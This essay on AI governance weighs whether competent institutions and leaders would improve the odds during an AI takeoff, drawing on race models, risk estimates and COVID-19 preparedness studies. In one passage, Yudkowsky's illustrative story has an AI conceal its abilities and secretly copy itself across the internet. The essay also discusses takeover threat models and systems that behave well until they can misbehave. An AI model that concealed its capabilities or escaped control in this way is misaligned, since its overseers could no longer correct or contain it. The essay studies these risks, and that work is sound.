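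Time lags are another reason to begin early. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not shorten this much. If people remain in charge, their decisions will depend on what they already know, and they may be unable to learn the background once events are moving quickly. Political terms normally last years, chief executives often stay about as long, and finding a successor can take months or more, so the people who hold these posts shortly before a takeoff will probably hold them during it.

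Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could promise that whichever reached superintelligence first would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources is worth more than a 20 per cent chance of having all of it. The average share is the same, but superintelligence would create so much wealth that even a fifth would be enormous, while the gamble would probably yield nothing. Once one side had won, it would no longer have this reason to share. Similarly, almost all Americans might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government, but people who later see a chance of gaining that power would resist any restriction.

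Early work could also change what help a superintelligence gives, and to whom. Gathering good data in a neglected field might bring useful AI assistance forward by a few months, which would be a long time during an intelligence explosion. Developers could settle in advance whether an AI adviser flatters politicians or challenges them. They could also decide what an AI system should do if it is told to uphold the American constitution and obey the president, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional.

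The reply succeeds against the claim that everything but alignment can wait, and its strongest examples are the seizure of power and the slow turnover of leaders. Its argument for an early bargain is weaker. A state with the only superintelligence could break its promise, and the other side might be unable to enforce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such commitments credible is very hard and hope that AI could help. For that to work, AI would have to become good at verifying agreements before one side had won.

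### A few insiders will decide

Frontier developers do much of their work in secret, and only a few people inside them will know enough to make the main decisions during a takeoff. On this view, the quality of legislatures, regulators and civil services hardly matters, because the technology will have changed again before these institutions find out what happened.

Yudkowsky described such a case in a written debate on takeoff speed (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). In his story, a research team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses an AI system to build a better version of itself. The excited researchers give the system ten times the computing power while seriously debating whether to alert Karnofsky, which they decide not to do. The system later conceals its abilities, builds a hidden copy of itself elsewhere on the internet and becomes superintelligent. Yudkowsky stressed that this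 was one possibility among many.

Nobody in the story consults a ministry, but the result still depends on human judgement. The researchers might have kept the computing power where it was, and someone they alerted might have stopped them. When fewer people decide, each person's mistakes matter more, because there are fewer colleagues to correct them. So under this argument, the competence that matters is that of chief executives, company boards and heads of government. Karnofsky thinks it could be crucial whether such people understand why misalignment might be hard to measure. He also thinks it could matter whether they would accept a lower chance of winning the race to improve everyone's odds.

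MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for leaders who are competent and quick to adapt, but also humble, emotionally stable and uninterested in power for themselves. They note that private companies already have reasons to select for technical ability. Governments often do worse, because their hiring procedures can reject skilled applicants who lack formal qualifications. But ability would not be enough, because a brilliant chief executive who wants to escape all supervision is more dangerous than a mediocre one.

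Outsiders have most of their influence before the takeoff, when they can still affect who the insiders will be. Voters and boards choose leaders, investors decide which companies grow, and journalists can expose misconduct. Machine-learning researchers can refuse to work for a company that crosses certain lines. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that researchers organise soon, because they will lose most of this influence once AI can do their jobs. On the illustrative dates given earlier, AI research would be fully automated in mid-2028, and the United States would inaugurate a new president about half a year later. The November 2028 election might then matter more to the outcome than a decade spent training junior officials.

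Those officials would still matter if they briefed the president or had the power to inspect a developer. The argument does show that a programme to improve decision-making across a whole government would spend most of its effort on people who will never face the relevant decisions, but it gives little reason to neglect the few officials who will face them.

### One careless developer is enough

Even excellent decisions by a cautious company might not protect anyone from other developers' carelessness. As chips and knowledge spread, more companies and countries will be able to build dangerous AI, and some will be careless. If one careless developer can cause a global catastrophe, better decisions by all the others achieve little.

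In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the most powerful developers all held back, he argues, that would delay the danger without removing it, unless progress in both chips and software stopped everywhere. Building a weak, safe system would not help either, because it would not prevent another company from destroying the world six months later.

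Competition could also make careful developers less careful. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the countries most willing to neglect safety might grow fastest and so gain influence, while more conscientious ones lower their standards to keep up.

Suppose that five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 41 per cent. Making one developer perfectly safe lowers this only to 34 per cent, but a common rule that halves the risk at all five lowers it to 23 per cent. So even on the sceptic's assumptions, institutions can make a considerable difference if they bind every developer.

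The most ambitious proposal for such a rule comes from MIRI's governance team. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and prohibit dangerous research while preserving access to current, safe uses of AI. Because the parties don't trust each other, much of the plan concerns verification. The team acknowledges that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

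Karnofsky thinks that too many people in AI don't want to slow down at all, because they don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He therefore disagrees with the common view that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would slow down if the others did. He works for Anthropic, which gives him an interest in this account, since it implies that the company would achieve little by stopping alone. If he is right, a treaty would not be enough until more leaders accepted the evidence of danger, and their ability to judge that evidence would matter a great deal.

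The argument also assumes that the rest of the world could not contain one misaligned system. Karnofsky finds this assumption plausible but not the best default guess, as long as aligned systems greatly outnumber misaligned ones and help defend against them. A cautious developer with a large lead could then protect more than its own customers. If attack is much easier than defence, the sceptic is right that one good company can't save the situation.

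### A plan to do without institutions

Some people feared careless rivals so much that they turned to a plan that would have bypassed governments almost entirely. The first team to build an aligned AGI would use it to stop everyone else from building a misaligned one. Yudkowsky calls this a "pivotal act", and his usual example in *AGI Ruin* is to burn all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this. He chose it as a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act would require, because he expected that people couldn't discuss any of the realistic options in public.

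He also argued that the plan has no safe, modest version, because an AI too weak to be dangerous could not stop every rival, and people can already do anything that does not require dangerous AI. He wrote that using AI to improve public debate would be "cool" but would not stop another company from destroying the world. The plan therefore requires developers to first solve alignment for a system powerful enough to carry out a worldwide attack.

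Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued against the plan in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He agreed that AGI could cause extinction and that other projects would probably build an unsafe one if the world let them continue, but he denied that the first team must therefore stop them by force. Before reaching AGI, he argued, that team would probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it could demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation.

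Critch also thought that merely intending to carry out a pivotal act would do harm. A company would have to recruit people willing to sabotage competitors, who would find it hard to cooperate with outsiders or, as the team grew, to trust one another. Rivals who heard of the plan would fear for their property and perhaps their safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. The team would feel pressure to act rashly before anyone could stop it. Critch didn't object to humanity developing equipment that could shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but he didn't want AI companies planning to build it.

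Some readers replied that Critch was too optimistic about everyone else. One wrote that it is no use telling a worried developer that the job belongs to the United Nations if the developer cannot convince the United Nations to care. Another sceptic told Critch to try first for a ban on gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new and sometimes more dangerous properties, because that should be much simpler. Yudkowsky had expressed similar doubts in Yudkowsky and Christiano, complaining that governments were not rushing to build more COVID-19 vaccine factories once rich countries had mostly got their doses.

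Two months later, Critch proposed an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). Several states and companies would each carry out part of a large change, so that nobody imposed it alone. His example was an "AI immune system", which would combine a much more secure internet with devices that used electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would control these devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused to take part. He said nobody could tell whether the proposal was less frightening until Critch made it more specific.

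These were fair questions, but they apply to Yudkowsky's plan too. A small team able to destroy the world's chips would have more unchecked power than any government, and the nearest government might well arrest its members and seize the system as soon as they used it. *Pivotal acts means something specific* defends the idea against broad objections, such as that heroism never makes a big difference in real life. It is right that general rules of this kind prove little about an unprecedented situation, but the team would still need better security, internal trust and judgement than almost any existing organisation has. So a plan meant to avoid depending on competent institutions still depends on one that is extraordinarily competent. Yudkowsky's later call for a worldwide shutdown and the treaty that MIRI's governance team proposed both rely on governments instead.

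### Nobody can predict what general reforms will do

Karnofsky's second reason for not concentrating on institutions was that the effects of any general reform depend on circumstances, which will change a great deal before and during a takeoff. It is therefore very hard to tell whether, for example, a new voting system would lead to better or worse decisions about AI. He preferred to work out which specific measures would most reduce the biggest risks, and then look for institutional changes that would help society evaluate those measures and act on them.

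Safety standards are the kind of measure he had in mind. In 80,000 Hours' *How AI could take over the world*, he argued that people who fear quite different dangers should all be able to support them, because a standard can require developers to measure a system's risks before releasing it. Any decision to release the system would then at least be an informed one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse favour general improvements for almost the opposite reason. An intelligence explosion would probably bring problems that nobody has imagined, so nobody can write specific measures for them. In their compressed century, they argue, even someone trying hard to look ahead would have missed many of the main challenges. Well-informed leaders who adapt quickly would have a better chance of handling unexpected problems.

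Specific measures can also have unpredictable effects, and a measure that works as intended can still make the overall situation worse. The blog post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a conflict between controlling AI and distributing it widely. A government that fears misuse might restrict the best models to trusted organisations and keep research secret. Those restrictions could make it easier for a few people to concentrate power, which is a reason to favour wide access and openness instead.

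Karnofsky's objection remains strong against reforms that are many steps away from any decision about AI. A new voting system would have to change who wins elections, then whom the winners appoint, then what advice those people accept, and any of these steps could fail. Providing technical staff and secure access to the best models to the officials who oversee frontier developers involves far fewer steps, although it too is a general improvement that would help with unforeseen problems. People who propose a reform should be able to name a decision it would improve and the person who would make that decision.

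## How large could the effect be?

How much competence matters depends on how likely alignment is to be hard but achievable, and on how much better good decision-makers would do than poor ones if it is. Nobody has measured either, but a calculation with invented numbers helps show where people disagree.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30 per cent chance that alignment is easy, a 30 per cent chance that it is unachievable, and a 40 per cent chance that it depends on how careful decision-makers are. Suppose also that in the last case poor decision-makers succeed 30 per cent of the time and good ones 70 per cent. The overall chance of success is then 42 per cent with poor decision-makers (30 points from the easy case and 12 from the case that depends on care) and 58 per cent with good ones, a difference of 16 percentage points.

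A sceptic who is fairly sure that alignment lies at one extreme or the other might give the middle case only a 10 per cent probability, and the same improvement would then add 4 points to the overall chance of success. For someone who gives it 80 per cent, the improvement would add 32 points. People who agree on the probability of the middle case can still disagree about how much good decisions would help in it. If a takeoff leaves too little time to act on good advice, competence might raise the chance of success there only from 30 to 35 per cent. With the middle case again at 40 per cent, the overall gain would be 2 points.

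Institutions might also change the probability of the middle case by giving developers more time. Suppose governments secured enough time to move 10 percentage points of probability from "out of reach" to "dependent on care". Good decision-makers would then succeed 65 per cent of the time overall, 23 percentage points more often than poor decision-makers without the extra time.

These figures compare a world with poor decision-makers to one with good ones, and leave out the difficulty of getting from one to the other. On the original numbers, a reform programme with a one-in-ten chance of making that change would reduce the risk of failure by an expected 1.6 percentage points. If failure killed everyone alive, that would still mean about 130 million fewer expected deaths, so some people consider such a programme worth attempting despite its low chance of success. But the estimate is a product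 of guesses, so halving any one of them halves the result.

The outcome also depends on whether a small group seizes power. Suppose this happens in a fifth of the cases where alignment succeeds under poor institutions, and in a tenth under good ones. Better institutions would then raise the chance of avoiding both misalignment and a seizure of power from 34 to 52 per cent. If the extra competence instead helped such a group seize power in two-fifths of the cases where alignment succeeds, the chance would be 35 per cent, and almost all the benefit of better alignment would disappear.

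### A race between rational teams

The temptation to give up safety for speed could determine success in the middle case. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this temptation mathematically. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

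For example, a team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.6. It loses to a less capable team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.5, which scores 0.7 and has an even chance of causing a disaster.

The model has three other quantities. The number of teams is n. Enmity, e, is how much each team minds a rival's success. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. With an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. If µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, but if µ is small, a team can gain a lot by cutting precautions.

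Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. They do this for the cases where no team knows any capability, each team knows only its own, and every team knows them all. A team can be unsure of its own capability even when it knows its resources. In 2013, researchers knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

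If two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, neither knows either team's capability, and both choose total safety, each has a 50 per cent chance of a safe victory. A team that cuts its safety to 0.9 raises its chance of finishing first to about 55 per cent, but a tenth of its victories are disasters, so its chance of a safe victory falls to just over 49 per cent. Neither team therefore has a reason to cut, and the risk of disaster is zero. If µ were 1, the same cut would raise the chance of a safe victory to nearly 54 per cent. Both teams would keep cutting until they reached a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races would end in disaster. In general, each team chooses a safety level of s = µ/(e × n), where e is the enmity and n is the number of teams, or total safety if that is more than 1.

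If each of the two teams learns its own capability, and µ is again 2, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, because a weak team has to take risks to have any chance of winning. If the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.1, the stronger team chooses 0.75 and wins, with a 25 per cent risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, the risk is 33 per cent.

If both capabilities are public, the leader has to hold off a follower that knows exactly how far behind it is. At total safety the leader would score only 0.5, and the follower could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.6. So the leader cuts its safety to 0.4, which raises its score to 1.1. The follower could match that only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. At this level of enmity, the leader's safety equals its lead. The risk for this pair is 60 per cent, and the average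 over all pairs is 42 per cent.

The model's most surprising result is that the same two teams are in more danger the more they know about each other. A large lead is an exception. If the follower's capability were 0.3 instead of 1.1, a leader that knew this could choose total safety and still win, while one that knew only its own capability would still choose a safety level of 0.75. But close races are common enough that knowing more raises the average danger.

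The formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects, and merging would also reduce the number of teams. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and the strongest of five is seldom weak.

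Total ignorance is never worse than the alternatives, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both enmity and µ are low. For two teams with enmity and µ both set at 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent if each knows only its own capability, 67 per cent if both know everything, and 50 per cent if neither knows anything.

### What a rule could do, and what the model omits

The teams in this model are already very competent in one sense, because they know exactly how dangerous each shortcut is and never miscalculate. Even so, with five hostile teams, about two-thirds of races end in disaster. The teams lack a rule that limits everyone's shortcuts, much as Schelling's hockey players went without helmets when no rule required them.

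In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion, a reader proposed adding a government regulator to the model. A simple version is a minimum safety level. With five teams, an enmity of 1, a µ of 2 and no knowledge of capabilities, each team would choose a safety level of 0.4. If a regulator required 0.8, all five would choose 0.8, and the risk would fall from 60 to 20 per cent. The most capable team would win with or without the rule. Each team's chance of a safe victory would double from 8 to 16 per cent, so all five should vote for the rule.

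This effect is much larger than the 16 points in the opening illustration, but it depends on a regulator that can measure safety accurately and reach every team. A team the rule didn't cover could overtake the others by taking fewer precautions. Real developers don't know their own safety level to within 10 points either, and may believe that a dangerous system is safe. In that case, better judgement would help individual teams in a way the model can't represent.

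The same reader objected that developers need some safety for their AI to be useful at all. A system that regularly ignored its instructions would be a poor product and a poor research assistant, so competition itself might stop safety from falling to zero. The objection is fair for faults that show up in everyday use, but competition offers little protection against a system that behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave.

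The race also happens all at once. Teams choose a safety level and one of them wins, with no warning along the way that might lead them to choose again. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that one could add uncertain information, unequal enmities or a gradual process. A gradual race would give institutions more chances to step in, but it would also give teams more chances to respond to a rival's safety cuts by cutting their own safety.

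In the model, teams learn only about capabilities and already know the danger, so the result on information can't capture the benefit of a warning that makes them more careful. The result therefore doesn't settle whether developers should have to report their progress, but it does bear on who should receive the reports. Rivals might learn from a public report how close the race is, which a confidential report to a regulator could avoid. However, secrecy can also make it harder for teams to trust one another enough to reach an agreement.

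A developer can also lose its lead to theft. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes a company that pauses because its newest AI system is dangerous, and then has the system stolen. The company is now level with a thief who is even less able to handle the system safely. In the model, a leader who knows that a rival has drawn level abandons safety entirely. Good computer security therefore helps a careful developer stay careful, though few people would think of it as decision-making competence.

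### Greenblatt's five plans

Some researchers have estimated the risk directly, without modelling it, for responses of different quality. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts scenarios by political will, meaning how much governments and companies are prepared to give up for safety. Plan A requires strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work during a slow, controlled takeoff. In Plan B, the United States government secures one to three years for this work. In Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months to work on safety, then quickly hands the work over to AI, perhaps in a "janky" way.

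Plan D has almost no institutional support. A small team inside a company gets a limited share of the computing power, tries to get useful safety research out of AI systems, and prepares for a handover that might be safe. Plan E involves hardly any dedicated effort, and the remaining task is to create more political will. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E.

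The gap of 68 points is more than four times the effect in the opening illustration. If the worst response succeeds 25 per cent of the time and the best succeeds 93 per cent of the time, then whether alignment succeeds must depend on the response in at least 68 per cent of cases. That is a strong claim about alignment, and somebody who shares Yudkowsky's view would reject it whatever they thought about governments.

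Both numbers are one researcher's judgements, since nobody has observed a takeoff under Plan A or Plan E. They are also partly circular, because reaching 7 per cent requires already believing that ten years of safety work would solve most of the problem. Greenblatt's critics can agree with him about what governments might do and still expect Plan A to fail. People who doubt that a takeoff can be controlled tend to think that any AI able to do the hardest safety research will already be too dangerous to trust with it.

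The gap doesn't isolate competence either. The plans differ in time, money and international agreement, and a determined government could gain two years and then waste them. The technology might also differ between the plans. Political will may be most likely to appear where the warning signs are obvious, and obvious faults may be easier to fix. If so, part of Plan A's advantage comes from an easier problem. But political will could also appear only after things have gone badly wrong, in which case the comparison would understate Plan A's usefulness.

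According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt was the second most accurate of 413 entrants in forecasting AI in 2025. That record is a reason to take his views on near-term progress seriously, though he underestimated how much AI research would speed up in 2026. It is much weaker evidence for the accuracy of his estimates of takeover risk under five imagined policies, because anyone will observe at most one of them.

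Social setting may also influence such estimates. One AI safety researcher admitted on a forum that a 10 to 20 per cent chance of takeover had come to feel low to him, although he still considered it terrible. He thought this was partly because he spent time arguing with people whose estimates were far higher.

On Greenblatt's figures, a campaign with a 5 per cent chance of moving the world from Plan E to Plan A, the largest gap, would reduce the risk by 3.4 points. A smaller improvement that was much more likely to happen could reduce it by more, and he recommends working mainly on Plans C and D. Those plans depend heavily on the leaders and staff of AI companies, which fits the earlier argument that a few insiders will make the main decisions.

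The AI Futures Project published a scenario called "Plan A" in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls it a wish list and not a prediction. It starts with the world heading for a poorly controlled intelligence explosion that would end in catastrophe or permanent rule by a technological elite, and then gives the United States extra foresight and determination. A scenario like this can set out which decisions would have to go well, but it can't show how much they would matter, because its writers decided that they would.

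### Christiano's coin flip

In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano said that if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" (transcript from Christiano and Wiblin). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that no human, including the American president, could stop them. Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, had been head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking for himself.

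He hopes the true probability is much lower, because he doesn't expect developers to take the very fastest route. Yet he thinks the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. He gave no number for this second case in the lecture, so we can't calculate how much he thinks good policy would reduce the risk. A fall from 50 to 40 per cent would fit his words, and a fall to 15 per cent might too.

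Christiano said he based his estimate of roughly even odds on neither a quantitative model nor a reference class, meaning a set of similar past events whose frequency one could count. Other people might say 10, 50 or 90 per cent, and he called any such figure an expression of subjective opinion.

His other recent figures refer to different events and periods. In September 2026 he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three, according to Gizmodo figures repeated in Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In the interview that Mowshowitz discusses, he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly more than 10 per cent if developers went ahead at full speed. Dir.bg's *Член на борда на OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as saying "maybe 20%" for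 a wider event, in which misaligned AI makes normal life impossible within a year, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage.

Christiano told his interviewer there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. Combined with a 50 per cent chance that people would lose control, that gives about 17 per cent. This is consistent with his figure of "significantly more than 10 per cent", though he didn't present that figure as the result of this calculation. A drop in a one-year figure can overstate the benefit of slowing down, because part of the drop would come from moving the danger into a later year. The delay saves lives only if people use the extra time well or never take the dangerous step.

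The evidence about the technology that had recently alarmed him included AI's performance on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Infobae, he had raised his probability from one-half to about two-thirds in two months that AI research could keep accelerating, though he warned that the data deserved little confidence. This evidence is a reason to expect a faster takeoff, but it doesn't show whether a well-run government would do better in one than a badly run government.

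Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) presents Christiano as someone who long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. A warning from someone with that view carries more weight than one from a lifelong pessimist, though he was never especially relaxed about the danger. Stiripesurse.ro's *Viitorul nu sună prea bine* reports an earlier podcast in which he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people died. He seems to have changed his mind more about how soon the danger will come than about how serious it is.

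He would hardly have joined OpenAI's board if he thought that boards' decisions made no difference. When he joined, he wrote that "if OpenAI rises to the occasion, we could significantly reduce risk", which Raj quotes in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. His choice to join is good evidence that he is sincere, but it also means that the experts closest to these decisions are partly a self-selected group who believe that decisions matter.

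Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to putting numbers on an AI catastrophe. Its two writers claim no expertise in AI and draw on years of disputes about environmental disaster. They advise readers to examine the actual paths to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind any seemingly precise figure. They expect new risks to resemble old ones more than people admit, and the remedies to be less sweeping than either alarmed or dismissive people suppose.

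Their advice is sound even for someone who finds Christiano more persuasive about the danger, because people can arrive at the same 20 per cent by trusting regulators or by believing that alignment is fairly easy.

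## What do past emergencies, exercises and the incidents of 2026 show?

COVID-19 is the closest thing to a test of whether better institutions get better results in a fast-moving emergency, because nearly every country faced the same virus within a few months. Countries with more effective governments seem to have lost fewer people, though that depends partly on how researchers measure the losses. Scores for formal preparedness predict losses less reliably. Crisis exercises and the AI incidents of 2026 show where delays arise, though they can't show which institutions do better. Much of the delay comes before anyone with authority knows what has happened.

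### Preparedness scores and the death toll

The Global Health Security Index gives each country a score from 0 to 100 for its ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The score also covers health systems, international commitments and the "risk environment", which includes how effective the government is. The index came out in October 2019, at about the time the pandemic began. Within months, researchers reported that the countries it rated best prepared had the highest recorded death rates.

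Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, studied 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They analysed infections per person and the infection-fatality ratio (the share of infections that end in death) separately, adjusting both for conditions that governments mostly can't control, such as altitude, season and the age of the population. They then tested whether the remaining differences between countries were associated with 28 indicators, including preparedness scores, hospital beds, corruption and trust.

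Neither the index nor the World Health Organization's own preparedness assessment predicted infections or the fatality ratio. Government effectiveness had no statistically significant link with either. Infections were lower in countries with more trust in government, more trust between people and less corruption, but none of these predicted the fatality ratio. If trust caused the difference, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections worldwide by about 13 per cent, and doing the same for trust in other people would have cut them by about 40 per cent.

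The study compares national averages at one point in history, and trust between people is usually low where incomes are unequal and officials corrupt, so the link between trust and infections may be due to something else. About 61 per cent of the variation in infections remained unexplained. The infection figures are also estimates, some of them very rough. Afghanistan's is 988 per 1,000 people, with an uncertainty range from 507 to 1,111.

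Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable view of preparedness in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They used excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) for 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. For each country, they calculated how many people would have died if COVID-19 had killed each age group at the same rate as in the United States, then divided the country's excess deaths by that number. A ratio below 1 means that the country did better than the United States after adjusting for age structure.

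Suppose a rich country with many old people would lose 3 people per 1,000 at American death rates for each age group but actually loses 2.4, while a poor country with a young population would lose 0.5 but actually loses 1. The rich country's death rate is more than twice as high, but its ratio of actual to expected deaths is 0.8 and the poor country's is 2, so the rich country did much better for its age structure. If the poor country recorded only a tenth of its deaths, its ratio would appear to be 0.2, and it would wrongly look like a model for other countries.

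Ledesma and his co-authors found that, before they adjusted for age, better-prepared countries had slightly more excess deaths, though the tendency was too weak to distinguish from chance. After the adjustment, better-prepared countries tended to have fewer, with a correlation of −0.39, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. Among countries of similar income, each extra five points on the index went with a ratio 0.21 lower, which is about 12 per cent of the world average of 1.79. Government effectiveness correlated more strongly, at −0.60, than the index as a whole.

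### Why the two studies disagree

Using excess deaths doesn't explain the disagreement, because Bollyky and colleagues also corrected their death figures for under-reporting, and both teams relied on the same research institute's estimates. But the two teams measured different outcomes. A country's death toll depends on both how many people catch the virus and what share of them die, so an advantage too small to detect in either might still show up in the total. For example, a country with 15 per cent fewer infections and a 15 per cent lower fatality ratio would have 28 per cent fewer deaths.

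The studies also adjusted for different factors. When Bollyky's team compared fatality ratios, they held body weight, smoking and air pollution constant. If a government had persuaded its citizens to stop smoking, the comparison would not count the lives this saved. Ledesma's team adjusted mainly for age and income, so their results can include such long-run benefits but are also more likely to reflect some other feature of well-prepared countries.

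A more serious problem is that Ledesma and colleagues no longer found their main result when they used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Many countries in Africa and Asia have no reliable register of deaths, so each group of modellers has to estimate the missing deaths statistically. In countries with low preparedness scores, the estimates behind the main result are generally two to three times the World Health Organization's. Ledesma's team suspect that the other two sets rely too heavily on reported deaths, and they cite a study in Zambia that found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. That is a reasonable argument for the estimates they chose, but it doesn't show that those estimates are right.

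Only the risk environment category was linked to lower mortality in all three sets of estimates. Because that category includes government effectiveness, the study gives stronger support to the claim that well-run countries lose fewer people than to the claim that preparedness scores predict which countries will do so. Three of the eight authors worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the organisations behind the index, so they had some reason to hope it would do well.

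Better institutions can also make a country look worse than it is, because they count more of what goes wrong. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries had more complete records of infections and deaths. Similarly, if a government ranked AI developers by how many incidents they reported, the developer that searched hardest for misbehaviour might rank worst.

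The relationship between preparedness scores and death rates also changed over time. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates. Vaccines had arrived in the meantime, and better-prepared countries may have been quicker to use them. A pandemic that lasts for years gives slow but capable governments time to catch up, but a fast AI takeoff might be over before they could.

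The most recent study suggests that much of the link between index scores and excess mortality comes from the difference between richer and poorer countries. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 59 countries with complete monthly death records and found that, across the whole group, higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. The link weakened when they compared countries only within the same group, advanced or emerging economies. They conclude that the index works better as a sign of a country's broader capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries.

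Splitting the countries into two groups also leaves fewer in each, with more similar scores, which makes a real effect harder to find. Still, crediting good institutions requires separating their effect from that of the wealth that usually accompanies them, and 59 countries are too few to do that convincingly. When Jang's team tested all six parts of the index together in 2021, early detection and, again, the risk environment did stand out.

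### The best-prepared country

The United States had the highest preparedness score in the world but only the 41st-lowest age-adjusted excess mortality among 57 high-income countries. Ledesma and colleagues attribute this to states following different strategies, early rules that kept laboratories from introducing tests quickly, and mixed messages to the public. They credit New Zealand's success to leaders who coordinated many institutions as events unfolded and to quick approval of the tools it needed. New Zealand, Australia and Iceland, the countries they hold up as successes, are all islands, which made it easier to keep the virus out.

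This case bears more directly on AI than the correlations do. The United States has several frontier AI developers and many of the people who understand their work. In 2020 it also had many laboratories and epidemiologists, but it couldn't get them working together quickly. Bollyky and colleagues conclude from their own results that the standard scores leave out poor leadership and dysfunctional politics.

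Their finding about trust probably transfers less well. Controlling a virus requires millions of people to wear masks, stay at home or accept a vaccine, and they are more likely to do so if they expect their neighbours to. The early decisions in a takeoff would involve far fewer people. Trust between rival developers, or between a developer and its government, could matter a lot, but surveys of the general public don't measure it.

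### What the pandemic might imply for AI

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, the AI safety researcher Krakovna (2020) asked whether a gradual takeoff would give institutions enough opportunity to cope. She used Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. People usually consider this safer because it lets them learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem. She argued that the pandemic had offered all three opportunities and that most institutions had wasted them.

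Governments had learned from SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but COVID-19 could spread from people without symptoms, so the old lessons didn't fully apply. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, but most neither stocked up on protective equipment nor expanded testing. As late as March 2020, people were still calling the danger overblown. Anyone who acted before there was a consensus risked looking foolish, and she expected the same with AI. She doubted that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless more competent institutions were in place first.

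One reader replied that most institutions had needed about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for the virus, but it would be ample if the relevant decisions about AI could be made over several years. This is a fair defence of institutions in a slow takeoff. In a fast takeoff, a two-month delay is worrying, because AI progressing at ten times its earlier pace would make 20 months' worth of progress in that time.

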